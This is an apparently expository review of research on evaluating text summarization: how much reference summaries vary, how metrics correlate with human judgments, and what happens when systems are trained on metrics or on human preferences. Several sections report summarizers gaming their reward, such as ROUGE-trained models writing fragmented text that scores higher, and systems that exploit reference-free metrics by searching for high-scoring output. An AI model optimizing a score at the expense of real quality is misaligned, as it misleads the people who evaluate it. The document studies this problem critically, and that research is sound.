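Good writers still differ from one another. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, measured how much a ranking of systems depends on whose summary happens to be the reference. They used three collections with several human summaries per document:

- SummEval has 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, each with the original reference and ten by crowd workers.
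- GUMSum has 48 documents from 12 genres, with five summaries each.
- DUC2004 has 489 news articles, most with four summaries of no more than 75 characters.

For each document, they drew one human summary at random, scored every system against it and ranked the systems by their average scores. They did this 100 times and calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings, so a higher value means the choice of reference mattered less. SummEval had 20 systems, 16 from before the era of large language models and four recent models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The other two collections had only the four recent models. BLEU, in the first row, is a word-overlap score from machine translation.

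| Metric | SummEval | GUMSum | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On SummEval, a tau of 0.51 means that about a quarter of all system pairs swapped order when the references were redrawn. With BLEURT, only about 7% did. For the two ROUGE-1 rankings that differed most, tau was slightly below zero, so one ranking was no use for predicting the other.

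Casola and colleagues conclude that metrics sensitive to meaning are steadier than those that count n-grams. The SummEval results support this, but those on the other two collections are less clear. BERTScore is the least steady metric on both, and ROUGE is almost perfectly steady on DUC2004. With four systems there are only six pairs, so swapping one pair changes tau by 0.33. BLEURT is the only metric that is fairly steady on all three collections.

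A metric can also give consistent rankings across different references without being accurate. For example, a metric that only counted the words in a summary would produce the same ranking whatever the reference said. With a single reference, BLEURT's scores for individual SummEval summaries generally matched human ratings less well than ROUGE's did.

To measure the variation on a single article, the researchers scored each human summary against all the others. On SummEval, the best and worst human summaries of the same article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average. The 20 systems' summaries of an article spanned less than 20 points, and the recent models' summaries spanned much less. Averaged over the 100 articles, the four recent models all scored between 35.9 and 37.5. The researchers caution that the human and machine ranges aren't directly comparable because they use different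 sets of references. Still, when leading models are less than two points apart, differences between human writers could easily determine their order on a small test set.

A large test set would average out much of the effect of who happened to write which reference. The full CNN/Daily Mail test set has more than a hundred times as many articles as SummEval, so this effect on its averages should be about a tenth as large. Averaging can't remove a fault that the references share, such as the choppiness of bullet points or the missing facts in XSum. The original CNN/Daily Mail references seem unusual. When Casola and colleagues scored them against the ten crowd-written summaries, they scored below every system on the n-gram metrics, with one exception. This shows that they differ from what people write when asked for a summary, but not necessarily that they are worse.

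For the study, three master's students in computational linguistics also rated the summaries of the 48 GUMSum documents on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which were written by models and which by people.

| Summaries | Coherence | Consistency with source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 |
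| Llama 3 (3B) | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 |

The paper says the models typically scored higher than people. Their lead was clearest in coherence, while people tied for second place in consistency and came a close third in relevance. These gaps are small, and the human summaries followed strict guidelines, unlike the references in the large benchmarks. The ratings are still a problem for any reference-based metric, because when a model writes about as well as the person who wrote the reference, a difference between the two texts is no longer a sign that the model did worse.

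### More references or none

Using more references makes rankings steadier. On SummEval, if ROUGE counts only the best match, as Lin recommended, it needs between five and ten references to become as steady as BERTScore is with one. Averaging scores over the references works better, making ROUGE-L steadier than BERTScore once both have more than three references.

It is less clear whether extra references bring the scores closer to human judgment. Casola and colleagues found that they did on SummEval, but that on GUMSum, which has stronger systems, they made no difference or slightly reduced the correlation. Kryściński and colleagues had found in 2019 that going from one reference to ten weakened ROUGE's correlation with ratings, for example from 0.14 to 0.06 for the relevance of extractive summaries. This is odd because SummEval's additional references came from that same project. One possible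 reason is that the raters in the 2019 study always saw the original reference first, unlabeled, and may have judged the other summaries by it. SummEval's ratings came from experts instead.

The other remedy is to drop the references and compare the summary with the source alone. This makes sense for faithfulness, since a faithful summary has to match the source. It is riskier as a measure of overall quality. Maynez and colleagues point out that the first sentence of any article always follows from the article, so a system could get a perfect score for faithfulness by copying it. They recommend pairing such checks with a reference-based score.

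Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) make a broader objection to reference-free metrics in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. Such a metric can score any possible summary of an article, so a program can act as a summarizer by searching for the summary with the highest score. Ranking other systems with the metric then means ranking them by how closely they resemble that summarizer. To demonstrate this, the researchers built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever sentence most improved the score on QuestEval, a metric that checks whether the source and the summary answer the same questions. These summaries beat those of every other system on QuestEval, but in one of two collections they were among the worst on ROUGE-2. Nearly all the systems also scored higher on QuestEval than the human references did, which the researchers interpret as a sign of bias against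 human writing.

That last inference is weak. The references came from CNN/Daily Mail, and human raters in Zhang and colleagues' study also rated them below most systems' summaries, so QuestEval's ranking may have been correct. Using ROUGE to show that the optimized summaries were poor has the same weakness. But the argument that a system can exploit a reference-free metric doesn't depend on either result.

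A judge can also use a reference as a guide without requiring the summary to match it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that language-model judges agreed with one another 81.4% of the time with a reference and 76.6% without one. The tests weren't specific to summarization, and judges can agree on a wrong answer, particularly if the reference contains it.

When research does need references, a small, careful collection is more affordable. At the $4 per summary that the freelance writers received, one new reference for every article in the CNN/Daily Mail test set would cost about $46,000. Ten references for each of 100 articles would cost $4,000, and the writers could all have the same instructions about who the summary is for.

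## How metrics are tested against human judgment

Researchers usually defend a metric, whether or not it uses reference summaries, by showing that its scores correlate with human judgments. The size of the correlation depends on how they calculate it, which summarization systems they include and what they ask people to judge, so the same metric can look excellent in one study and nearly useless in another.

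### System level and summary level

Suppose that J systems each summarize the same n documents. Let m(i, j) be the metric's score for system j's summary of document i, and let h(i, j) be the human score for that summary. System j's average scores are M(j) and H(j):

- M(j) = [m(1, j) + … + m(n, j)] / n
- H(j) = [h(1, j) + … + h(n, j)] / n

The two correlations are then:

- system level: corr{ (M(1), H(1)), …, (M(J), H(J)) }
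- summary level: [r(1) + … + r(n)] / n, where r(i) = corr{ (m(i, 1), h(i, 1)), …, (m(i, J), h(i, J)) }

System-level correlation averages the scores before correlating them, while summary-level correlation correlates the scores first and then averages the correlations. An example with two systems and three documents shows that the order matters.

| Document | People: A minus B | Metric: A minus B | Same winner? |
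|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | No |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| 3 | −1 | +3 | No |
| Average | +0.33 | +0.33 | Yes |

System A has the higher average score in both the human ratings and the metric, by the same margin, so Kendall's tau at system level is 1. On the three individual documents, tau is −1, 1 and −1, which averages −0.33. The metric's ranking matches the human ranking of the systems overall, but reverses the human ranking of the summaries for two of the three documents.

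A team choosing between two systems needs a metric that works at system level, where errors on individual documents can cancel out. The metric has to work at summary level if it is used to pick the best of ten drafts, or as a reward during training, where the model learns from the score of each summary.

### Two large studies of news summaries

Fabbri and Kryściński built SummEval, with its 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, to test metrics on the output of neural networks. Experts rated summaries by 16 systems from 2017 to 2019 on four qualities, each from 1 to 5:

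- coherence: whether the sentences build into a well-organized whole
- consistency: whether the source supports every statement (in other words, faithfulness)
- fluency: whether the individual sentences are grammatical and properly formatted
- relevance: whether the summary contains the important content and nothing else

They compared these ratings with scores from 14 metrics, using eleven references per article for the metrics that need them. The table gives the system-level tau for six of the scores and for two simple statistics that aren't meant to measure quality.

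| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| *Average length of copied passages* | *0.16* | *0.65* | *0.39* | *0.29* |
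| *Summary length* | *−0.03* | *0.43* | *0.26* | *0.16* |

If there are no ties, a metric with a tau of t ranks a share (1 + t)/2 of system pairs in the right order. On relevance, ROUGE-1 therefore gets about 71% of pairs right and ROUGE-L about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words, did best on both coherence and relevance, but with so few systems and so many metrics, its lead could be due to chance.

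ROUGE correlates better with human ratings of consistency than of relevance, which is odd because it doesn't use the source document. Fabbri and Kryściński suggest that this is because the systems copy heavily, and the row for copied passages supports their explanation. A system that copies long passages will rarely make things up, and its summaries also tend to share more phrases with the references. ROUGE could therefore predict faithfulness without measuring it, and the correlation would probably disappear among systems that rephrase faithfully.

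Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, tested more systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive, on another 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. They broke each reference summary into content units, about 10.5 on average, and had crowd workers mark which of these facts each system's summary conveyed instead of rating it. For example, one reference about a Bayern Munich match contained 13 facts, so a summary that conveyed seven of them would score 0.54.

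ROUGE looks considerably better by this standard. Deutsch and colleagues calculated a system-level tau of 0.73 for ROUGE on these judgments, compared with 0.45 on SummEval's relevance ratings. The difference is probably partly because Bhandari and colleagues' workers measured how much of the reference's content a summary conveyed, while SummEval's experts judged what was important in the article. Neither ROUGE nor the content units give a summary credit for a main point that the reference leaves out, so their scores can agree even when both are wrong.

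Bhandari and colleagues found that ROUGE-2 was significantly better than the other metrics they tested on the abstractive systems and on all 25 systems together. On the extractive systems, no metric was significantly better than the rest. Metrics that did best on older data did poorly on the new summaries. For example, MoverScore, which measures how far the word meanings of one text would have to shift to match the other, was among the best on data from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to DUC, but its system-level correlation on the new extractive summaries was 0.05.

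Yet on the same extractive summaries, MoverScore's summary-level correlation was 0.74, so a metric can also do well at the summary level and poorly at the system level, the reverse of the worked example. One plausible reason is that the extractive systems were about equally good on average. A slight bias for or against some system's style could then put the systems' average scores in the wrong order, even if the metric usually scored the better summaries of each article higher.

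### Why a wide spread of systems raises the correlation

Telling a good system from a terrible one is easier than telling two good systems apart. Suppose a metric's score for each system is the system's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, the metric's Pearson correlation with quality is 3/√(3² + 1²), or 0.95. If the systems are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²), or 0.45, even though the metric is just as accurate. A correlation computed across all the entries in a contest, like those Lin reported, is therefore weak evidence of how well a metric separates two systems of similar quality.

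The TAC collections contained human judgments only for summaries that were mediocre by 2019 standards, so *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) compared metrics with one another. Peyrard used a search program to generate about 160,000 summaries of the TAC topics, aiming for high scores on each of five metrics, and kept those that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric. The correlation (tau) between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L fell from 0.53 on the older summaries to −0.19 on the high-scoring ones. Even between ROUGE-2 and another metric based on pairs of consecutive words, it fell from 0.89 to 0.28.

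Peyrard had no human judgments of the new summaries, so the study can't show which metric to trust. But the metrics rank the same strong summaries differently, so some of them must disagree with people's ranking.

*Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment on CNN/Daily Mail to test whether the problem is specific to strong summaries. It divided each article's summaries into thirds by average score. Kendall's tau between BERTScore and ROUGE-2 was 0.70 across the full range, but 0.32 in the bottom third, 0.41 in the middle and 0.36 in the top. Of the 15 pairs of metrics, eight agreed less in the top third than in the bottom third and seven agreed more. The metrics agreed less when scores were close together, and high scores made no consistent difference.

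Peyrard had considered this explanation and rejected it because the high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the possible range and the older ones 35%. But the older summaries came from real systems and the high-scoring ones from a search program, so the two sets also differed in other ways. Peyrard's rule for keeping summaries probably also lowered the correlations. A summary that scored low on one metric was kept only if it scored high on another, which by itself makes the metrics look opposed. The comparison of thirds doesn't have this problem, and its explanation is more convincing.

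The same study found that metrics agreed less when the reference rephrased the article heavily. It therefore advises caution about using automatic metrics on datasets such as XSum.

Deutsch and colleagues calculated tau between metric scores and human judgments using only pairs of systems whose metric scores differed by less than a chosen amount. When they limited the pairs to those within 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, about the average gain that papers report, ROUGE's tau fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval and from 0.73 to zero on Bhandari and colleagues' data. BERTScore did somewhat better on SummEval, with a tau of 0.77 for all pairs and 0.42 for the 20% of pairs with the closest scores.

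These figures are rough because only about 24 pairs of SummEval systems were within 0.5 points, and a tau of 0.08 corresponds to getting 13 of them right and 11 wrong. The human rankings are also uncertain. When the researchers redrew the 100 judged articles at random, the rankings from two draws agreed at a tau of at most about 0.85, and close pairs are the most likely to swap. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough judgments for a definite conclusion. Their results leave no good evidence that ROUGE works for small differences, though they don't prove that it is worthless for them.

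"Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics" recommends computing each system's metric score on the full test set, as papers do when they report results. Earlier studies used only the 100 articles that people had judged. Using the full set cut the variance of the metric scores by about 99% and narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. With the earlier method, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2 on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so that method could barely distinguish a useless metric from an excellent one.

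### BERTScore: comparing words by meaning

BERTScore tries to solve ROUGE's problem with synonyms. It uses BERT, a language model from Google, which turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the surrounding words. Words with similar meanings in similar contexts get similar vectors. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute a vector for every word in the reference and the candidate.
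2. For each reference word, find the most similar candidate word and record the similarity, which is at most 1. The average of these values is recall.
3. Do the same for each candidate word to get precision, then combine the two into F1.

The candidate "Judges dismissed the challenge" scored 0.18 on ROUGE-1 against the reference "The court rejected the appeal on Monday". With invented similarities for illustration, if the best matches for the seven reference words score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, recall is their average, 0.69. The last two are low because the candidate doesn't mention a day. If the candidate's four words score 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, precision is 0.85. The resulting F1 of 0.76 reflects most of the meaning that the paraphrase shares with the reference.

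Opposites are still a problem because words like "rejected" and "accepted" occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors may be quite similar. If their similarity is 0.8 and the other six words match perfectly, "The court accepted the appeal on Monday" scores 0.97, which is still higher than the accurate paraphrase.

*Methods for Text Summarization Evaluation* (Deutsch, 2022) found that BERTScore, like ROUGE, mainly matches nouns and function words, not the combinations of words that express a fact. If a summary names the right people but gets their relationship wrong, most of its words will still closely match words in the reference. Any flaws in the reference also affect BERTScore.

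### Question answering: comparing facts

A question-answering metric checks whether a summary lets a reader answer particular questions. QAEval, which Deutsch and colleagues developed, takes its questions from the reference:

1. A program picks out the noun phrases in the reference, such as "the court", "the appeal" and "Monday".
2. A language model turns each one into a question that has the phrase as its answer, for example "When did the court reject the appeal?"
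3. A second model tries to answer each question using only the candidate summary.
4. The program compares the answers with the original phrases, either requiring an exact match or giving partial credit for shared words, and averages the results.

QAEval comes closer to measuring shared information, since containing the word "Monday" isn't enough if the question-answering model can't connect it to the right event. Deutsch found that questions about noun phrases covered 91% of the information that human experts had marked as content units in the references. On 2008 TAC data, QAEval correlated more strongly with human ratings at the system level than every other method in the comparison, including the experts' own content-unit scores.

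At the summary level, QAEval did no better than other metrics and sometimes did worse. Deutsch attributes this to the answering model's many mistakes, which average out over a whole system's summaries but not within one summary. The model was trained on a different kind of text and was less accurate on summaries. When people answered the questions instead, in a small trial on TAC summaries, the summary-level correlations rose sharply.

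These models can reintroduce two of ROUGE's weaknesses. If the candidate is "Judges dismissed the challenge", a model may correctly answer "judges" when asked who rejected the appeal, but get no credit because the answer shares no words with the expected answer, "the court". If the candidate is "The court accepted the appeal on Monday", a model may wrongly answer "Monday" when asked when the court rejected it. QAEval also doesn't measure coherence, and it won't penalize an invented fact that none of the questions covers.

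QuestEval scores a summary without a reference by generating questions from both the article and the summary and looking for the answers in the other text. Questions from the summary test whether the article supports it, and questions from the article test whether the summary covers the content. Most details in an article don't belong in a summary, so another model estimates which questions matter. It learned this by predicting which questions the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries would answer, so a metric that scores summaries without references can still depend on them through its training.

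### Entailment: checking claims against the source

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary for faithfulness, a program gives the model the source as the first text and the summary as the second. If the source is long, the program can divide it into passages and the summary into sentences, score each sentence against every passage, keep the sentence's highest support score, and average those scores across the summary.

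Suppose the source contains "The court rejected the appeal on Monday. The company may take the case further." A good entailment model should label "Judges dismissed the challenge" as supported and "The court accepted the appeal" as contradicted. It should label "The company will take the case further" as unsupported, because the source has "may" rather than "will". Entailment can therefore catch reversals and exaggerations that barely change a word-overlap score, and it needs no reference summary.

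A metric that measures only faithfulness gives a high score to a summary that accurately reports a trivial detail. If the metric also divides the source into passages, it can wrongly penalize a summary sentence that correctly combines facts from two distant passages, because neither passage supports the sentence alone.

How well an entailment-based metric agrees with human judgment depends heavily on the entailment model it uses, so the metric's name alone isn't enough to judge its quality if the model can change. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tried several models on short hotel summaries. The support scores of two older models correlated with human judgments of errors at only 0.07 and 0.08, while those of a newer model, based on ModernBERT, reached 0.67.

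### The argument that reference-free metrics are biased

*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) reviews many metrics that don't use references. Deutsch and colleagues call such metrics "inherently biased and limited" because each one acts like a hidden summarizer and gives higher scores to systems that resemble it.

One machine translation metric scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it. The German sentence "er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater" means that a man has a bad hangover, but "Kater" also means a male cat. The metric's highest-scoring translation said that the man has "only one powerful cat", and it scored much higher than the correct human translation. Any translator that makes the same mistake as the metric's model will get credit for it.

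To test the idea on summaries, the researchers took the extractive summaries they had built to score highly on QuestEval and used them as references for scoring every system with QAEval. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with the systems' ordinary QuestEval scores. Evaluating a system with QuestEval was therefore roughly the same as measuring how similar its summaries were to those references, so a system could lose points for writing a better summary that differed from them.

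The argument has a gap, though. A person who reads an article and rates a summary of it is also a reference-free judge, and would rate some possible summary highest without being a bad judge. The summary a metric rates highest is a problem only if it is a poor summary, and researchers have to measure how often that happens for each metric. Deutsch and colleagues themselves found less bias in a translation metric trained on human ratings. They also cite an earlier study of the "powerful cat" metric that found no evidence that the metric's bias had distorted the ranking of systems.

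A system can exploit even a fairly good metric by running it during a test and submitting the summary that scores highest. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend using these metrics as diagnostic tools, not as measures of progress. The same concern applies to LLM judges that work without a reference summary.

The researchers accept that there is no obvious alternative for faithfulness. A team can use an entailment checker to find suspicious sentences without training its summarizer to score well on it. If the team does tune its summarizer on the checker, a subsequent rise in the average score is weak evidence of better summaries.

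### A glass ceiling

*The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics by how they ranked systems. It found that newer metrics and older ones such as ROUGE resembled one another much more than they resembled human judgments. Combining the metrics helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. Human ratings of different qualities, such as content and readability, predicted one another better than all the automatic metrics together predicted any one of them.

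Deutsch found a similar pattern at the summary level on TAC data. Other metrics correlated with human content-unit scores at about 0.6, the same as ROUGE-1, and with ROUGE-1 itself at about 0.8. Metrics intended to measure meaning were still scoring summaries much as a count of shared words would.

Comparing metrics with human ratings may make the limit on metric performance look lower than it is. An annotator who likes a summary may rate both its content and its readability higher, and the two ratings will then predict each other for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The limit isn't absolute either. In Deutsch's comparison on SummEval, QAEval's correlations were significantly higher than those of the other automatic metrics. However, no metric in these studies has been shown to be able to replace human readers when comparing closely matched systems.

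### Why a simple word count did well in 2025

Schmidtová and colleagues tested metrics on a commercial task very different from summarizing news. The travel site trivago uses a language model to write "highlights", short summaries of what makes a hotel special. For each of 120 highlights written by Google's PaLM 2, 19 to 22 people judged whether the hotel's description supported the text. The researchers compared each metric's scores with the percentage of people who found an error. In a second set of 496 highlights, written by the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash, two crowd workers per highlight marked the exact words that were wrong.

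The table shows how strongly a high score on each metric went with fewer reported errors, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings.

| Metric | First set (about 20 judges) | Second set (2 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| AlignScore (based on entailment) | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.58 | 0.08 |
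| BLEU | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.39 | 0.06 |

On the first set, counting words beat every trained metric except one. The count measured what share of each highlight's words occurred in its source, the hotel description. Because it used no reference, a faulty reference could not distort the scores, and highlights were not penalized for choosing different content from another writer. The result therefore doesn't contradict the weakness described above, which concerns overlap with a reference.

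Word counting also suited the likely errors. The second set's annotation guide gives the example of a highlight that calls a hotel "pet-friendly" when the description never mentions pets. An invented detail like this usually adds words that aren't in the description, so a word count will detect it. The count would miss a highlight that said "pets welcome" about a hotel whose description said "pets not welcome". Schmidtová and colleagues accept that the method can fail on negation and recommend it only as a cheap complement to other evaluation.

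They suggest that trained metrics did worse because they were trained on the mistakes of older systems. Newer models make different mistakes, and hotel descriptions differ from news. The success of the newest entailment model fits this explanation, but that model also had more training data, so the study doesn't show which of the two mattered. A metric that counts words isn't trained, so it avoids this problem, but its results also vary with the material. According to *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey of systems that summarize spoken language, ROUGE scores match human judgments less closely when the source is a spontaneous conversation with hesitations and several speakers.

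Different versions of one metric can also produce apparent conflicts. BERTScore's correlation with errors in the first hotel set was 0.58 for precision but 0.39 for F1. F1 includes recall, which here mostly measures what the highlight left out of the much longer description, and leaving something out isn't an error. The choice mattered even more on SummEval, where BERTScore's tau with consistency was −0.19 for precision, 0.04 for F1 and 0.66 for recall. For relevance, Fabbri and Kryściński reported a tau of 0.43 for BERTScore's F1 version, while Deutsch and colleagues reported 0.77 for BERTScore on the same systems. Fabbri and Kryściński used eleven references per article, and the two teams may have used different versions or settings of BERTScore, but neither paper explains the gap.

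Finally, a correlation can be low because the human judgments are poor. All the metrics did far worse on the second hotel set, where each highlight had only two judges and only a third of the crowd workers passed both attention checks. Experts at trivago examined 20 annotations of each error type and found no error in slightly over half of the marked passages. A metric that correctly gave those highlights high scores would have had a lower correlation as a result.

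## Leaderboard gains and the reversal of rankings

Scores on CNN/Daily Mail were still rising, although Retkowski's phrase "diminishing returns" suggests that progress had leveled off. Grusky lists the ROUGE-1 scores of five leading systems next to that of Lead-3.

| System | First released | ROUGE-1 | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | – | 40.34 | – |
| T5 | 2019 | 43.52 | 3.18 |
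| BART | 2019 | 44.16 | 0.64 |
| PEGASUS | 2019 | 44.17 | 0.01 |
| SimCLS | 2021 | 46.67 | 2.50 |
| BRIO | 2022 | 47.78 | 1.11 |

All of these systems are now obsolete, but their scores are a useful record of what researchers were working toward. People who speak of a plateau may mean any of three things:

- The scores had stopped rising.
- Each gain was too small to mean anything.
- The scores kept rising, but the summaries did not improve to match.

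Scores kept rising after 2019, when Kryściński and colleagues saw stagnation and the best of their systems scored 41.59. Within three years BRIO scored six points higher, and *Momentum Calibration for Text Generation* reported 48.88 in December 2022.

The complaint about small gains is better founded. Papers reported an average gain of only half a ROUGE point, and Deutsch and colleagues found that when two systems' scores were that close, ROUGE predicted how people would rank them little better than chance.

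Small gains can still add up. Deutsch and colleagues compare the field's progress to training a neural network, which takes many small, noisy steps that go in the right direction on average, though some go the wrong way. Ten gains of half a point make five points, and they were not surprised that ROUGE correctly ranked systems five to ten points apart.

This argument assumes that a point of ROUGE still represents the same improvement in quality as scores rise. That may not hold if researchers find ways to raise the score that have little to do with quality, which is more likely when they train systems directly on ROUGE.

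### Training on the score

Summarizers ordinarily learn to predict each next word of the reference, an objective related to ROUGE but not identical to it. ROUGE can't directly replace that objective because training relies on calculating how a tiny change in the network would affect the objective, and a count of matching words either jumps or stays the same.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, got around this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and learns from a reward. For each training article:

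1. The network writes a summary by drawing each word at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned.
2. It writes a second summary by always choosing the most probable word.
3. A program computes the ROUGE-L score of each summary against the reference.
4. If the random summary scored higher, training makes its words more probable. If it scored lower, training makes them less probable.

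Training minimizes (r₂ − r₁) × log p, where p is the probability the network gave the random summary, r₁ is that summary's ROUGE-L score and r₂ is the other summary's score. If r₁ is 0.42 and r₂ is 0.38, the first factor is −0.04, so raising p lowers the product.

Paulus and colleagues warned that training on the ROUGE objective could raise ROUGE scores without making summaries more readable or relevant, so they trained another version on a weighted sum of that objective and the ordinary training objective. Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five workers rating each summary.

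| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

(These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the first table, because this version of the dataset had codes in place of names.)

The version trained only on ROUGE got the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst ratings. One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the Bahrain Grand Prix because of a fault in his car. The ROUGE-only summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 and 44.00 for the other two versions' summaries. It began well but broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It also appeared to put Button ahead of another driver in the race he hadn't started. Fragments like these can raise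 the score because the F1 version of ROUGE can reward unnecessary words. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, often stopping mid-sentence.

The last row of the table suggests that training toward ROUGE doesn't have to ruin a summarizer if something else keeps the language readable. Adding ROUGE to the ordinary objective raised the scores and both human ratings, though the ratings rose by only about 0.3 points. The system in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) also used reinforcement learning, to select which sentences to rewrite. People compared its summaries of 100 articles with those of See and colleagues' system and judged them better on both relevance and readability.

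### Ranking a system's own drafts

In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a way to train toward ROUGE without reinforcement learning. They had noticed that BART could produce very different drafts for the same article. On average, its best draft scored 53.99 on ROUGE-1 and its worst 33.48, a difference nearly three times the gap between Lead-3 and BRIO. But BART gave the better draft a higher probability only 54.8% of the time.

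They therefore had the model write several drafts of each training summary, ranked the drafts by ROUGE and trained the model to give higher-ranked drafts higher probabilities. For every pair in which draft i ranks above draft j, the training objective adds a penalty:

max(0, f(j) − f(i) + margin)

Here f is the logarithm of the draft's probability, adjusted for length, and the margin grows with the distance between the two ranks. Suppose the better draft has f = −0.60, the worse one has f = −0.50 and the margin is 0.01. The penalty is then 0.11, and it falls to zero once the better draft's f is at least 0.01 higher than the worse one's. The researchers added this penalty to the ordinary next-word objective, and the combination worked best with a penalty weight of 100.

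After training, the model gave the better of BART's drafts a higher probability 79.6% of the time. It scored 47.78 on ROUGE-1. Liu and colleagues used the same program to score BART and got 44.29, so differences in ROUGE settings can't explain the gain.

Liu and Liu (2021), in *SimCLS*, had already pursued the same goal by training a second model to choose among BART's drafts. They described their aim as bridging the gap between the learning objective and the evaluation metrics. The two largest gains in the table after T5 therefore came from bringing training closer to the evaluation metrics. *Momentum Calibration for Text Generation* (2022) also ranked drafts by ROUGE, rather than BERTScore or similar metrics, because ROUGE was faster to compute.

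Some signs suggest that BRIO's summaries really were better than BART's. Of the 11,490 references in the test set, 331 contain the phrase "click here", a leftover from the websites. BART learned to imitate this and wrote the phrase in 96 summaries, while BRIO never did, probably because drafts with the phrase tended to score badly. BRIO also copied less. About 24% of the pairs of consecutive words in its summaries didn't occur in the article, compared with 9% for BART. Choosing designs by score reduced copying here, although the Lead-3 results suggested that it can favor copying.

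Liu and colleagues also trained a version that ranked drafts by BERTScore. It raised the ROUGE score too, from BART's 44.29 to 47.53, which they took as evidence that their method wasn't exploiting the weaknesses of a single metric. But both metrics compare a summary with the same reference, so a system that learned to imitate patterns in the references would do better on both. The paper's main text reports no human evaluation that could distinguish between these explanations. *BRIDO* (2025), which builds on the method, points out that the drafts BRIO treats as better have higher ROUGE scores but do not necessarily contain less invented content.

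### Training on people's preferences

Two years before BRIO, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different target. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they trained a summarizer to write what people preferred. They worked mainly with Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries.

Paid labelers read a post and two summaries and picked the better summary. From about 64,000 such choices, the researchers trained a reward model, a language model that gives any summary a score r. They trained it to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the chosen summary scores 2 and the other scores 1, the scores imply a 73% chance that the labeler would pick the chosen one. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer to write summaries with high scores.

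People preferred summaries from models trained with human feedback to the Reddit users' own. One such model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), won 61% of these comparisons. A model about ten times larger that had learned only to imitate the users' summaries won 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback won about 70%, or 65% after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries.

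"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" compared ROUGE with reward models as optimization targets. A summarizer wrote many drafts, and labelers judged the highest-scoring draft on each measure against the reference summary. Choosing from more drafts optimizes the measure harder. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models.

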